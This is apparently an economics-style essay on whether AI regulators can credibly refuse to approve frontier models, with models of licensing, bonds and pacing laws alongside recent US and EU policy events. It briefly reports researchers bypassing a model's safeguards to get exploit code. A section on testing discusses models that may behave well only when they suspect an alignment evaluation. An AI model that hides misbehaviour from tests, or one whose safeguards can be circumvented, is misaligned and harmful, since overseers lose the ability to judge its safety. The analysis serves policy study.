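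Companies can also test many high-risk systems on members of the public outside a sandbox. They need an authority's approval for the plan, the participants' consent in most cases, and a way to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Such testing is the act's closest equivalent to the beta test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, although it applies to hiring software and similar tools rather than to frontier models.

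The EU has separate rules for frontier models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission may therefore learn about a model while it is still being trained, but it has no power to stop the training. The company must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can run its own tests, and it can restrict or recall a model.

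The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, and the EU also postponed the deadline for setting up sandboxes. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also lets more systems avoid the duties, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

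### California, New York and Illinois

Laws in three US states require large frontier developers to disclose information, but none lets the state block a model's release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

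New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. The audits start in 2028.

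These laws may still affect design indirectly. An incident report can help a victim sue or lead an insurer to charge more. An auditor can find that a company hasn't followed its own framework, but a company can pass the audit by following a weak one.

The future of the state laws is uncertain. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to counter state regulation of AI (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

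### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government largely left frontier developers alone until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials in Washington. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

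Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to select those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

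The government already had people who could do some of this testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. The tests focus mainly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A system could go through them without anyone measuring whether it makes politics more polarized or fraud easier.

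The 30 days begin once a model is nearly ready for its first outside users, when its training cost is already sunk. Developers can ask earlier whether a model still under development will be covered. But they learn only that the government would like access, and it is hard to take a classified threshold into account when designing a model.

### Two releases in June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

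On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the ban an escalation in the use of export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the Commerce Secretary confirmed this, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

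Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. If so, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because anyone who wanted that code could get it elsewhere. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, and officials who had just seen one safeguard fail had reason to wonder whether others would too. Removing the model for a few weeks while they checked may have been sensible even if the original flaw was minor.

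The government also got something in return for lifting the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after the company agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic lists include earlier access for government testers and computing power for their research.

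Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request before a release. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the model launched with around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

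The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* draws a connection, arguing that the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. This would fit the earlier argument about reputation, in which a regulator has to refuse one valuable system in public before developers take its threats seriously. The timing makes the connection less clear, however. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and already expected that it might have to stagger the release, though it had not expected such strict limits.

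### Is this approval?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied the FDA for decades. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Ezell treat mandatory testing and a veto as the two essential parts of approval regulation.

Formally, the US order contains neither. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets it as ruling out an "FDA for AI" while creating a government benchmark that a mandatory regime could later use. In practice, the government decided in June who could use two companies' models and when. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) therefore calls the order a de facto preapproval regime, and objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass.

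Both descriptions are partly right. The government showed that it could exercise a veto, but it did so through export controls and informal pressure, without a fixed test. This is a poor way to influence design, because developers can't build a system to meet a standard they don't know. If they know only that officials may object, they will mostly try to stay on good terms with those officials.

The government finished a more detailed framework in August but kept it private. Semafor reports that some in the industry feared companies would not take part because they knew too little about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even those at the White House meeting couldn't scan or photograph the document, and that the framework had no process for public incident reports. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Secrecy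 also makes it harder for a regulator to commit to its rules, because outsiders can't tell whether it has broken a rule they haven't seen.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework covers only closed models. Yet testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall their weights once they are published.

| Regime | Who tests | Who can refuse a first release | Who can reverse a release |
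|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Usually the company | An outside body in some cases, otherwise nobody | National authorities |
| EU, frontier models | The company, and the Commission if it wishes | Nobody in advance | The Commission, unless the weights are public |
| US executive order | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | Nobody on paper | Nobody under the order, but see export controls |
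| California, New York, Illinois | The company | Nobody | Nobody |

All the powers to refuse or reverse a release apply to systems that already exist. Only the EU's sandboxes give an authority a formal chance to object during development, and participation is voluntary for companies.

### What companies promise

Guerreiro and colleagues compare Project Glasswing to a beta test, and the comparison fits in some respects. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, people learned from using it, and a wider release followed. Fable 5 came less than three months after the restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

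The comparison fails because trusted partners couldn't show whether hostile users would get past the safeguards. To test this, Anthropic says it relied on thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff. After the restricted release, Anthropic also chose an option between approval and refusal that the model doesn't include. It built a safer version for the public and kept the more dangerous one for its partners.

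Anthropic itself chose the partners and judged the results, and it could have released the model to everyone on the first day. A company that bears part of the harm or values its reputation may still run a useful test, but its decision doesn't show what a regulator with different aims would do.

Anthropic's own commitments show how easily such promises can change. In 2023, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company would pause training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures weren't good enough. In February 2026, the company replaced this with a weaker commitment, which no longer promised a pause regardless of what its competitors did. It said that tests had given less clear answers than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the necessary protections couldn't be achieved by one company.

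A regulator that breaks a promise may have to answer to a court or a legislature, but Anthropic could rewrite its policy without anyone's permission. California's law limits this a little. A large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine a developer for false statements about whether it is following its framework.

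### Why a rule gets weaker

Time inconsistency, new information and political pressure can all delay or weaken a rule, but the evidence should look different in each case.

Time inconsistency should involve the same officials, with the same aims and no surprising news, abandoning a rule because somebody has already spent money or released a product. They would still like to apply the rule to future systems, and an informed observer could have predicted the reversal when they announced the rule. A typical sign would be an exemption for finished systems combined with a strict rule for new ones.

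If new information is the reason for a change, officials should be able to name the new fact and explain why it changes the decision. Nobody should be able to predict the direction of the changes. A regulator that loosens its rules nine times out of ten is probably responding to something other than evidence, or it started with estimates that were too pessimistic.

If political change led a regulator to weaken a rule, the weakening should follow elections, appointments or meetings with lobbyists. It will often apply to systems that nobody has started to build, where sunk costs could not explain the leniency. Records of who met whom, earlier drafts of the rule and officials' forecasts would help distinguish these explanations, especially if the officials wrote the forecasts before the pressure began.

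The US order looks mostly political. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to IAPP, a privacy association, the earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the final order gives it 30. The twelve days between the postponement and the signing were little time to establish that a review needs only a third as long. Still, lobbyists sometimes bring real information, and a company may have explained what a three-month delay would cost.

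New York's law changed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, negotiated with the governor, has no such ban. The ban had never applied to anyone, so sunk costs are an unlikely reason for dropping it.

The return of Fable 5 looks more like a response to new information, since the government had seen more test results and a new filter by the time it lifted the controls. But lost sales and customer anger were also growing every day. We would learn more from a case in which the tests had gone badly and the pressure to restore access was just as strong.

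The EU's delay is harder to classify. Late standards are a real obstacle, and officials may not have known how late they would be. But companies that expect a postponement have less reason to prepare. If enough of them wait, enforcing the original date would take many useful systems off the market, so delaying becomes the better choice, as in the flood plain example. This explanation would be more likely if companies had cut their preparations before the Commission announced any delay because they expected one, and less likely if they had tried to comply but got stuck without the standards.

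Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for changing its policy. It cited the poor quality of tests, which is new information, and the slowness of governments, which is a political fact. Time inconsistency would be the more convincing explanation if the company had a nearly finished model that the old policy would have made it hold back.

### Carpenter's case for and against an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell make a case for approval regulation of AI, but they doubt that governments could simply copy the FDA. They argue first that testing and the regulator's power to refuse approval support each other. A regulator that controls entry to the market can insist on particular tests, because companies need the results to get in. Since the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would, companies test more than they would choose to.

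Approval also influences how companies behave over many years. In medicine, the newest drugs earn the most, so even a very profitable company depends on future approvals and wants the regulator to trust it. This should apply at least as strongly to AI developers, whose leading models go out of date within months. This dependence gives the regulator some power over developers, which the earlier examples leave out because they consider only single decisions.

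The first argument against approving AI models the way drugs are approved is that the product does not stay fixed. Every patient who takes a drug gets the same molecule, but an AI model changes when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools, and each change can alter the risk. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and evidence about one version might be of little use in assessing the next. Companies that build services on a model may also make changes that its developer never tested.

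It is also hard to know what to test for. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have good ways to measure that damage. With AI, people may not be able to list the possible harms, let alone assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. This uncertainty about harms is a serious problem for the formulas in earlier sections, which all assume that the regulator can quantify expected harm.

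A regulator also has to know that a company has built a model and run the required tests. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and there is no comparable workforce for AI. Even in medicine, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years after the FDA approved the drugs. Large training runs are at least easy to notice, because they need huge data centres. Oversight is also easier if only a few companies can afford such runs.

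Carpenter and Ezell also ask whether approval should begin before deployment, since somebody could steal a model that its developer never released. They suggest that a regulator might have to approve large training runs or the data centres that host them. Their reason is security, but if the regulator could veto a system at that stage, it also wouldn't have to threaten to let a finished one go to waste.

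*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Carpenter (2024), recommends building an approval regime step by step, partly because governments may be able to reverse AI policies more easily than other regulations. That is a good reason to experiment when nobody knows which rules work. But if governments can easily reverse a rule, developers have less reason to believe it will still apply when their next system is ready, a drawback that Carpenter's summary does not mention.

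### What current tests can reveal

Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

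The model was not necessarily hiding anything in those cases. A person who suspects that a security guard is watching may have had no plan to steal. But good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects a test, because a dangerous model might also behave well. Bad behaviour is still informative. Tests of ability have a similar imbalance. A model that breaks into a well-protected network has shown that it can, but one that fails may be unable to or may not have tried.

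In the earlier example where a perfect test was worth 21, a test that passes harmful systems with probability m is worth

21 − 42m.

Suppose a harmful model misbehaves exactly when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, independently each time, a single scenario would miss the problem 96% of the time. Fifty scenarios would miss it only 13% of the time and 100 scenarios less than 2%, so the longer test would be worth about 20.

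This result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. The other 4% of cases may offer no opportunity to do harm. If so, a thousand more scenarios of the same kind would reveal nothing, m would be close to 100%, and the regulator should refuse the system even after a perfect score. The figure of 96% is consistent with both this possibility and independence. To tell them apart, testers would need to vary how convincing the same scenario is and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

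Worse tests also affect what developers build, and the effect isn't always bad. The table shows what happens with the modest and ambitious designs when harmful systems sometimes pass the test.

| Chance that a harmful system passes | Regulator's response to a pass | Developer builds | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Approve | Ambitious | 0 |
| 30% | Approve | Ambitious | −15 |
| 50%, and the regulator knows it | Refuse | Modest | +15 |
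| 50%, but the regulator trusts the test fully | Approve | Ambitious | −25 |

Once harmful systems pass the test more than 40% of the time, a pass no longer justifies approval. The regulator then wants to refuse the ambitious system even if it passes, so developers expect a refusal and build the modest one. A bad test thus makes the threat of refusal credible without any commitment. This works only because the example includes a modest design worth approving without a test. Without one, society would only lose the chance to find out which ambitious systems are good.

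It also works only if the regulator knows how bad the test is. In these examples, the developer earns 55 on average if the regulator trusts the bad test and 25 if it doesn't, so the developer, which knows the most about the test's weaknesses, has good reason not to disclose them.

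## Ways to make a regulator's commitment credible

The threat to refuse an ambitious system is hard to carry out because the regulator decides after the developer has spent its money, so the most direct remedy is to decide earlier.

### Licensing before development

In the example with two designs, society gains $15 million from the modest system and nothing from the ambitious one, after development costs. If the developer needs a licence before it starts, the regulator compares these gains and refuses the ambitious design because refusing is the better choice at that time. The developer then builds the modest one.

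A developer might start the ambitious design without permission, expecting the regulator to license the result. The regulator probably would, but it could also fine the developer. A fine only transfers money, so society gains nothing if the regulator waives it. Any fine that costs the developer more than 5 on average makes the ambitious design less profitable than the modest one. Selling the system would reveal that the developer broke the rule, but the developer could still use it secretly inside the company.

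The regulator also has to judge a system before anyone can test it, which is the harder problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Forecasts made before a model is trained must be even less reliable.

Forecasts of how likely a design is to pass its tests may not need to be very good. Suppose half of all ambitious designs are certain to pass and half have an even chance, and developers want to build both kinds. The first kind is worth 20 to society and the second is worth 0. A regulator that could tell them apart would get 17.5 on average, and one that refused every ambitious design would get 15. A forecast helps only if it is right more than 75% of the time, but even a perfect one would add only 2.5. It would add far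 more if some ambitious designs were worth ten times as much.

Some risks, such as theft of a model's weights, are easier to check in advance than the model's behaviour. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the company's alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A regulator could require good security before training starts without predicting what the model will be able to do.

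The regulator could also review the project partway through, when it has more evidence. Suppose, as before, that a developer whose ambitious project is stopped or fails its test goes on to build the modest system. If the developer has already spent x of the 20 and the system has a chance p of passing, the regulator will want to let it finish when

p ≥ (20 − x)/25.

| Already spent | Chance of passing needed to continue |
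|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 15 | 20% |

Each delay improves the evidence but lowers the standard the regulator will want to apply. Developers therefore have a reason to spend heavily before the first review. Chips don't count towards this spending if the developer could use them for a more modest system instead, but the cost of a training run does.

### Bars written into law

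A legislature could forbid the regulator from licensing certain systems, whatever their tests show. If the regulator gave in and licensed one anyway, a court could cancel the licence.

The legislature can change its own law, and it has the same reason as the regulator to do so, because a system that has passed its test is worth 40. But legislatures are slow. If lifting the bar takes more than a tenth of the ambitious system's useful life, the developer expects a profit below 25 and prefers the modest design. For a system that will be out of date in a year, a tenth is about five weeks. So a bar can influence what developers build even if everyone expects the legislature to lift it eventually.

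Developers can respond by lobbying before the system is ready. They can also try to weaken the standard before it takes effect. New York dropped its ban on models posing an unreasonable risk before it took effect.

If only the regulator can sue to enforce a legal bar, it can in effect drop the bar by not suing. A law that also lets states or injured people sue would prevent this, though competitors might find ways to use such lawsuits to delay a rival. Courts also need a measurable limit, such as a cap on training compute, but developers may be able to stay under the limit with an equally risky system.

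A power to block a system is a weaker commitment than a bar, because officials can choose not to use it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that includes such a power. That power would let officials refuse harmful systems, which they already want to do, but it wouldn't help them refuse useful ones.

### A regulator more cautious than the public

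Central banks face a similar problem with inflation. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a government can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People believe this banker will keep inflation low because the banker wants to. But a banker who cared only about inflation would do too little to protect jobs when the economy suffered a shock.

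An AI regulator could be cautious in the same way. In the two-design example, a regulator that counted all harm at twice its real size could keep the ban and still approve the modest system. Any multiple between about 1.7 and 4 has the same effect, but above 4 the regulator refuses both designs.

This caution makes society worse off when there is no modest alternative. If a system worth 100 with a known harm of 60 costs 20 to develop, society loses a net gain of 20 when the regulator refuses it. The cautious regulator gains society 15 in cases like the original example, so it is worth appointing only if those make up more than 57% of cases.

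The government also has to avoid interfering with the regulator. After a good test, a government that shares the public's view of harm would gain 40 by overruling the regulator. A government that can easily replace the head of the agency hasn't really delegated the decision. Fixed terms of office and a protected budget make overruling the regulator slower and more visible, but they don't remove the temptation.

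Malladi gives a reason why officials might become cautious without anyone choosing them for it. In this model, people blame the regulator both for releasing bad products and for holding back good ones, and the blame grows with the size of the mistake. The regulator doesn't know how likely each case is and wants to limit the worst possible blame. In the simplest version, where no evidence is available, the best approach is to allow the product into a share of the market equal to

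G/(G + L),

where G is what society would gain from a good product and L is what it would lose from a bad one.

If nobody could test the ambitious system, G would be 40 and L would be 100, so the regulator would allow it into about 29% of the market. A developer that expected to keep only that share would earn 29 − 20 = 9 from the ambitious design, so it would build the modest one instead. Developers can believe that the regulator will limit the release because the limit protects the regulator itself.

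Fear of blame stops helping the regulator keep a ban once a test has settled how much harm the system would do. If everyone knows that the harm would be only 60, the regulator can expect blame only for holding the system back, so it approves the system fully. This is also the case in which the ban is hardest to keep.

The outcome also depends on which mistakes the public blames the regulator for. Suppose the public blamed it three times as heavily for holding back a good system as for releasing a bad one. The regulator would then allow the untested system into 55% of the market, and the developer would earn about 35 and choose the ambitious design. An AI system with many users could produce this imbalance, because people notice when they lose access to a product but may never learn what caused a more polarized election.

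In Malladi's full model, firms run costly trials and can hide the bad results. The regulator announces in advance how much approval it will give for each amount of evidence. Under the best rule, it may never give full approval, even to a firm that could prove its product better than the existing one. Malladi assumes the regulator can commit to this rule. Without that commitment, a regulator that had seen the proof might well want to approve the product fully.

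### Licence fees and bonds

A regulator can also ask developers to bet their own money on the safety of their systems. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which every provider pays an entry fee and then chooses a licence that caps the price it may charge, depending on the test results. The aim is for compliant providers to expect to recover the fee, and for non-compliant ones to expect a loss and stay out.

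For example, suppose the fee is 10, and a licence is worth 40 after a pass and nothing after a failure. A compliant provider passes 90% of the time, so it expects to earn 36 before the fee and enters. A non-compliant provider passes 20% of the time, so it expects to earn 8, which is less than the fee, and stays away. The regulator doesn't need a perfect test or any knowledge of how the system works inside.

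Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate all providers correctly only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Many ordinary rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a system must be at least 80% accurate for each of two groups of people. A model that is 70% accurate for the first group and 100% for the second fails, and so does a model with the reverse pattern. But a provider that picks one of the two at random for each user averages 85% for each group, so it passes without improving either model. A regulator that excludes such mixtures will also exclude an honest provider whose single model is 85% accurate for both groups, because the test results are the same.

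Checklists are particularly prone to this problem. Each requirement may work well alone, but a provider that fails any one of them is non-compliant, and mixtures can then pass.

Enforcing the scheme creates its own commitment problem. If the fee keeps out every non-compliant provider, then any provider that fails the test must be compliant and have failed by bad luck. Blocking the sale of its system would waste a good system, so the regulator would be tempted to ignore the result. Non-compliant providers that expected this would pay 10 for a licence worth 40.

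A bond lets the regulator penalize a provider that fails the test without taking a good product off the market. Suppose every provider pays the fee of 10 and may sell, but loses a bond of 50 if it fails. A compliant provider expects to earn 40 − 10 − 5 = 25, where 5 is its expected loss from the bond. A non-compliant provider expects to lose 10.

Bonds could also stop an overconfident developer from choosing too ambitious a design, which a release fee does not do. Under a fee equal to the remaining harm, a developer that put its chance of passing the test at 90%, when it was really 50%, expected 16 from the ambitious design and 15 from the modest one. If the developer also forfeits a bond of more than 10 when it fails the test, it builds the modest system. A developer that correctly put its chance at 95% would still build the ambitious one as long as the bond was below 60.

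This method can also fail when the developer is confident. A developer that is 99% sure of passing expects to lose almost nothing, so the bond would have to exceed 460 to change its mind. Few companies could leave that much money with a regulator for a project of this size, and large companies could do so more easily than small ones. The regulator might also return the bond to save a struggling company that many people depend on.

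### Amodei's proposals

In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a law that would use some of these methods. He rejects a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The law would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Lifland (2026) quotes the main proposals at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

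The government could block training, internal use and release if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The power to block training matters most for commitment, because it lets the government refuse a project before the developer has spent the money.

A standard of unacceptable risk may not be enough, though. In the two-design example, the regulator would test the ambitious system and refuse it if it failed. Only a system whose benefits exceeded its harm would reach the public, so officials might reasonably call the risk acceptable. The case against the ambitious design is that the modest one would be better, but the standard doesn't require a comparison with alternatives.

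Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During this time, a company could not use a much stronger new model to make later ones more capable. The wait is meant to prevent each model from building the next without human understanding.

Under a fixed wait, officials don't have to judge how dangerous each model is, and an evaluator inside the company can check whether the company is following the rule. Each wait is also short, so the government gives up less by enforcing it than by banning a finished system. If the law let the agency lengthen the wait but not shorten it, companies would have little to gain by pressing for an exception.

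But the wait applies to research, and the developer could still sell the model at once. The wait would therefore have little effect on whether the developer chose the modest or the ambitious design, unless it wanted the ambitious one mainly to help build the next model.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports both the power to block and the waiting period but considers the wait too short. In the group's model, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates from a very wide range, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Otherwise, a company could try to avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to trigger the rule.

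Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version of the wait voluntarily. Under the same model, waiting 14 days each time throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether. A voluntary wait is also easy to abandon. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related objection to Amodei's earlier essay, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. The November proposals would partly address this by legally requiring the evaluators.

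Westover objects to relying on case-by-case blocking at all. Westover argues that evaluators may approve dangerous models, because risk assessments are too immature to settle whether a model is dangerous and the pressure to continue is strong. Judgements without clear standards also allow favouritism, and a company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe. Westover prefers limits that apply now, such as a six-month wait or a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research.

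This argument fits the economics well, because a limit already in force doesn't depend on someone making a painful decision later. Officials still have to resist calls to lift it, however. The disadvantage is that such limits slow down safe projects as well as dangerous ones.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that careful management can make the risks small. State laws could make a regulator's commitment more credible because a developer would need more than one authority to give in. But they could also let one badly run state block a system that everyone else had good reason to want.

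### Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

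Under these rules, the government would lose even the threats it can normally carry out. In the two-design example, an ambitious system that fails its test does $200 million of harm, which is below the $1 billion threshold, so the government couldn't block it. The developer would release the system untested unless the fear of lawsuits stopped it, and society would lose 50 on average, the same as without approval regulation.

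Requiring that a risk be imminent also rules out most early decisions. A model that a company only plans to train can hardly pose an imminent risk, so the government would have to wait until the company had spent the money to train it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. The court would therefore have to weigh the same harms that make regulators give in, including the developer's own losses.

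Hashim considers Anthropic's draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that has licensing requirements for evaluators. The draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Under the draft, the department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

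The draft would make one government promise more credible, the promise not to block a model for anything less than an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic had good reason to want that after it had to switch off two models in June. A developer that fears arbitrary reversals may not build useful systems. But a defined procedure with a right of appeal would also reduce that fear, without requiring the government to prove an imminent catastrophe first.

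Anthropic has said that it will revise the wording on state laws. Its head of federal affairs says the draft doesn't contain everything Anthropic wants and that the ideas about slowing development were too new to turn into legal text (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That could explain why the draft has no waiting period, but it is a weaker explanation for why the draft makes blocking a model so difficult.

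### Competition between countries

Early licensing works in the two-design example because the regulator prefers the modest system before anyone has spent money, but foreign competition can change that preference.

Suppose that if the regulator refuses the ambitious design, a foreign company will build a similar system with probability r. That system would cause 30 of harm in the regulator's own country, through misuse or a lost advantage. If the domestic company builds its own version, assume that the foreign one has no effect. Refusing the ambitious design at the start is then worth

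15 − 30r,

compared with 0 for allowing it. The regulator will want to refuse only if r is below 50%. At 80%, refusal is worth −9, so developers will expect approval even when the regulator decides early. The temptation to save a finished system also grows, from 20 to 44.

Companies can make a regulator's commitment problem worse by playing governments against each other. *AI regulation*, a study of regulatory competition, describes how companies can share their gains with places that keep their rules weak, and how governments can respond to each other's policies with similar ones.

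But the foreign threat may be smaller than it looks. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. In the example, if refusing the domestic project lowered r from 80% to 40%, refusal would be worth 3 and the regulator would again prefer to refuse.

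Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China has regulated AI seriously since 2021 while remaining competitive, which is evidence that regulation doesn't always make a country fall behind. But China's most important rule, from 2023, mainly controls the content that public AI services produce, so we can learn little from it about what a country would lose by refusing to approve its most capable systems.

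An international agreement would help by lowering r directly. If it reduced r from 80% to 20%, refusal would be worth 9. Each government would still be tempted to approve a valuable finished system, so the countries would do better to agree on which projects may start than on which finished systems they may sell. They would also need a way to check large training runs in each other's territory.

The longer a country wants to slow down, the more agreement it needs from other countries. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months, which would leave room for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years and therefore requires coordination with China. Amodei also wants coordination, along with continued export controls, and welcomes a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Sharing information about accidents may help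 governments agree on limits later, though a hotline doesn't itself restrict anyone.

Waiting for an emergency before negotiating would be risky. Westover argues that companies help coordination by slowing down now, because the sacrifice shows that they are serious. If they only commit to pausing later, the pause may come as a surprise and leave too little time for an international agreement.

### What a fixed rule gives up

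Every device that makes refusal credible also makes it harder to correct a mistaken refusal. Suppose a ban on ambitious designs is in place, and there is a chance g that research will soon show that they are certain to pass their tests. With the ban, society gets 15 whatever the research shows. Without it, developers build the ambitious design in either case, so society gets 20 if the research is favorable and 0 otherwise, or 20g on average. The ban is better if g is below 75%.

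If good news made the ambitious design worth 200, the ban would be better only if g were below 7.5%. A permanent ban is therefore most attractive when the systems it excludes are at best slightly better than the alternatives. Frontier AI is a difficult case because some systems could bring very large benefits, such as new medical treatments, while others could do harm on a similar scale.

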